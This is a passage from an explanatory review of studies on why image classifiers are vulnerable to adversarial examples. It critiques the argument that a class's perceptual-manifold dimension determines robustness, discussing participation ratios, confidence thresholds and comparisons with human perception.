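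| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio | Recognisable classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,060 | none |
| 43.2% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | none |
| 60.0% | 307 (dog), 289 (horse) | dog, horse |
| 71.1% | 140 (horse), 133 (dog), 80 (deer) | horse, dog, deer |

Even the network with 71.1% robust accuracy produced recognisable samples for only three of the ten classes, all of them four-legged animals. Samples from nearly all the other classes looked like noise. The researchers judged this themselves rather than through a human experiment.

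The search never reached 90% confidence for "horse" in the record classifier of Bartoldson and colleagues or for "dog" in another robust network. Dogs and horses are among the classes with the lowest dimensions in the table, so leaving them out may make the average dimension of these two networks look too high.

The results on ImageNet were similar. The researchers tested nine classes, lowered the confidence threshold to 80%, and used only networks with at least 70% accuracy on unaltered photographs. For a standard ResNet-50, the participation ratio exceeded 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. The ratio again fell as robust accuracy rose. Samples from the lowest-dimensional classes showed textures, parts of objects and patches of matching colour, but apparently few complete objects.

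CLIP, which was not adversarially trained, accepted images even for a random string of letters. Those samples looked like noise, as did the samples for "a photo of a bedroom".

### The argument from dimension to robustness

Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric explanation of adversarial examples. If the images that a network classifies as "cat" extend in almost every direction, some of them lie close to any photograph of a dog, and an attacker can reach one by changing the photograph slightly.

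A simple model in their appendix roughly estimates the distances by treating the images of a class as a solid ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D colour values. The difference between two random values from 0 to 1 has a variance of 1/6, and only the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent necessarily add to the distance. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is therefore at least (D − d)/6. With D = 3,072 and d = 3,060, this minimum is 2, or an ℓ2 distance of about 1.4. For comparison, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 permits changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.7. If d is 250, the minimum squared distance is 470, or a distance of about 22.

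They call the difference between people and networks "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. If each direction has ten distinguishable levels, 10 dimensions allow 10¹⁰ different images and 250 dimensions allow 10²⁵⁰. They conclude that networks cannot become robust until the dimensions of their classes match those of human concepts. They see the same curse of dimensionality in aligning AI systems more generally, which also have to behave well across exponentially many inputs.

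High dimension doesn't imply large volume, though. A region in which each of the 3,072 colour values can vary over 90% of its range has the full number of dimensions but fills only 0.9³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻¹⁴¹, of the space of images. The measurements show that almost any starting point has accepted images near it, but not how much of the space accepted images fill.

The explanation fits standard networks much better than robust ones. A squared distance of 600 corresponds to a typical change of about 113/255 in every colour value, and Salvatore and colleagues found only slightly shorter distances when they started from photographs instead of noise. Yet the most robust networks still misclassify more than a quarter of the test images when each colour value can change by at most 8/255, about 14 times less. Most of those errors are therefore very unlikely to occur in the 90% region. An attack only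 needs to make a wrong class score highest, which can happen at 40% confidence.

Robustness doesn't strictly require a low dimension either. A classifier that makes no errors within the perturbation budget around any photograph could be changed to answer "dog" with 99% confidence for every image outside those budgets. Its robust accuracy would still be perfect, but its "dog" images would now extend in every direction. Some robustness is also possible with a very high dimension in real networks. The network with 43.2% robust accuracy had a participation ratio of 3,016 for "frog", almost the maximum.

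The correlation across the 18 networks is still informative, but it doesn't show that lower dimension causes robustness. None of the networks was trained specifically to reduce its dimension, so the study didn't test whether changing dimension changes robustness. Adversarial training could cause both the lower dimension and the robustness. It makes a network's scores change more slowly as the pixels change, so small alterations succeed less often and a search from noise has to go further.

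Haldar et al. (2026) give another explanation of adversarial examples in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*. They attribute them partly to training that stops before the network has converged in directions along which natural data don't vary. They found that training longer or using a more powerful optimisation method significantly improved robustness without adversarial training.

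### The starting noise and the confidence threshold

Part of the measured dimension comes from the search's starting images. Random noise has a participation ratio of 3,072, because every colour value varies independently and by the same amount. A standard network reaches 90% confidence after a very small change, so its samples are still nearly the original noise, and the figure of 3,060 comes mostly from that noise.

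If the search started from images of a single random colour instead, the starting images would vary in only three directions, one each for red, green and blue. If the standard network again needed only small changes, the participation ratio would be close to 3 for the same network and class. The number of dimensions therefore depends heavily on the choice of starting images. Gupta and colleagues also found confident answers to meaningless images when they started from black, so the existence of such answers does not depend heavily on that choice.

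This also helps explain why the samples look so different from the recognisable animals that Santurkar and colleagues produced with a robust classifier. Those images started as blurred patterns, which contain little fine noise that could hide an object. Penalising fine noise during the search, as Feather and colleagues did for metamers, would help show whether the samples are unrecognisable because of leftover noise or because robust networks' classes really differ from people's.

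Another difficulty is that the same confidence threshold is stricter for robust networks than for standard ones. Robust networks are usually only 60% to 70% confident about test images that they classify correctly, whereas standard networks often reach 85% or more. A threshold of 90%, or 80% on ImageNet, therefore selects images that a robust network classifies more confidently than most real photographs, although such confidence is ordinary for a standard network.

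With a threshold of 65%, the search on a robust network would end sooner and leave more of the noise in place, so the participation ratio would probably be higher than 250. The common threshold may therefore make robust networks look closer to people than they are and account for part of the correlation between dimension and robust accuracy.

Confidence can also change without affecting robust accuracy. Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 70% and divides the rest equally among the other nine classes. If we double all its scores before converting them to probabilities, "dog" rises to 98%. The network's decisions, and therefore its errors under attack, stay the same. But many images that were below the 90% threshold are now above it, so the perceptual manifold is larger. Adjusting the threshold to each network's usual confidence would make the comparison fairer.

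### The human side of the comparison

Salvatore and colleagues use photographs from each class to represent the images that people would accept. People also recognise dogs in sketches, in silhouettes and through heavy visual noise. A picture of a dog stays recognisable after a faint change in any direction, so the set of images that people accept as dogs has all 3,072 dimensions in the strict geometric sense.

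Faint changes barely affect the participation ratio, but some larger changes that people tolerate would raise it. Suppose photographs of dogs have a variance of 20 along each of ten directions and none along the others, which gives a ratio of 10. If the dog fills only half of the picture and random pixels fill the rest, the dog contributes a variance of 10 along each of the ten directions, and the noise contributes 1/12 along each of 1,536 others. The ratio is then 228²/1,011, or about 51. If the dog fills only a third of the picture, the ratio is about 123. People would still recognise many of these dogs, so 10 is too low for the full set of images that people would call a dog.

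The comparison also uses different kinds of samples for people and for the network. A standard network confidently assigns most dog photographs to "dog", and those photographs would have a participation ratio of about 10 for the network as well. The network's figure is 3,060 instead because the researchers searched for unusual images that it accepts, but didn't do the same for people. Noise is still not a plausible image of a dog, but the ratio between the two numbers doesn't measure how much larger the network's category is.

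Fort and Ganguli had measured the same kind of region before, in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022). They took random flat slices through image space and searched each one for an image that the network assigned to a given class, usually with at least 50% confidence. If a search succeeds in slices with few dimensions, the region must have many. For well-trained CIFAR-10 networks, they estimated that the region for each class has more than 3,000 dimensions.

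In their experiments, however, better networks generally had a higher dimension. The dimension rose with the amount of training data and the width of the network, and networks with a higher dimension were more resistant to noise and other image damage. Averaging the predictions of several networks was an exception, since it improved performance but reduced the dimension. They did not test adversarially trained networks, and they defined dimension differently, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. But a lower dimension is not a sign of robustness in general.

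The 2022 study also gives a participation ratio of 260 for natural photographs of one CIFAR-10 class, while the later estimate is about 10. The higher figure, which would mean that the most robust networks already match photographs on this measure, conflicts with other data in the same appendix. There, about 98 directions contain 90% of the photographs' variance, which limits the ratio under the formula above to 98/0.9², or about 121. The figure of 260 must therefore come from a different calculation or an error, and is no reason to reject the later estimate.

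### Directions of variation and searches from photographs

Two sets of images can vary in the same number of directions without sharing any of them, so matching the number of dimensions would not be enough. Salvatore and colleagues compared the main directions of variation in the networks' samples with those in natural photographs. The overlap was about chance level for standard networks and only slightly higher for the most robust ones.

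Robust networks did better on a broader measure, how an image's power is spread across spatial frequencies. In natural images, power falls steeply as patterns become finer, roughly in proportion to 1 divided by the square of the frequency. Samples from standard networks had about equal power at all frequencies, like random noise. Samples from robust networks had relatively more coarse structure, though still less than photographs. This fits the shift towards coarser patterns in the cue-conflict tests.

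A search can also start from a photograph instead of noise. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reversed the usual attack by changing each image by at least a given distance while keeping the network's answer correct. On CIFAR-10, standard networks still gave the correct answer with almost 100% confidence at an ℓ2 distance of about 16, even for pictures that looked like coloured noise. Another network, used as a stand-in for human observers, recognised only 48.5% of the altered images.

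Random noise of the same size reduced the second network's accuracy further, to about 15%, so Borji's images kept more information about the class than images with random noise did. A pilot study with five people also found a gap between the original network and human observers, but five is too few for a reliable estimate.

Borji also attacked an adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy and found no reduction in the attack's success rate. An attack counted as successful if the network gave the same answer once the image was the required distance from the original. A photograph of a dog can change by that much and become a picture of a different dog, so the success rate doesn't measure whether people could still recognise the images used against the robust network.
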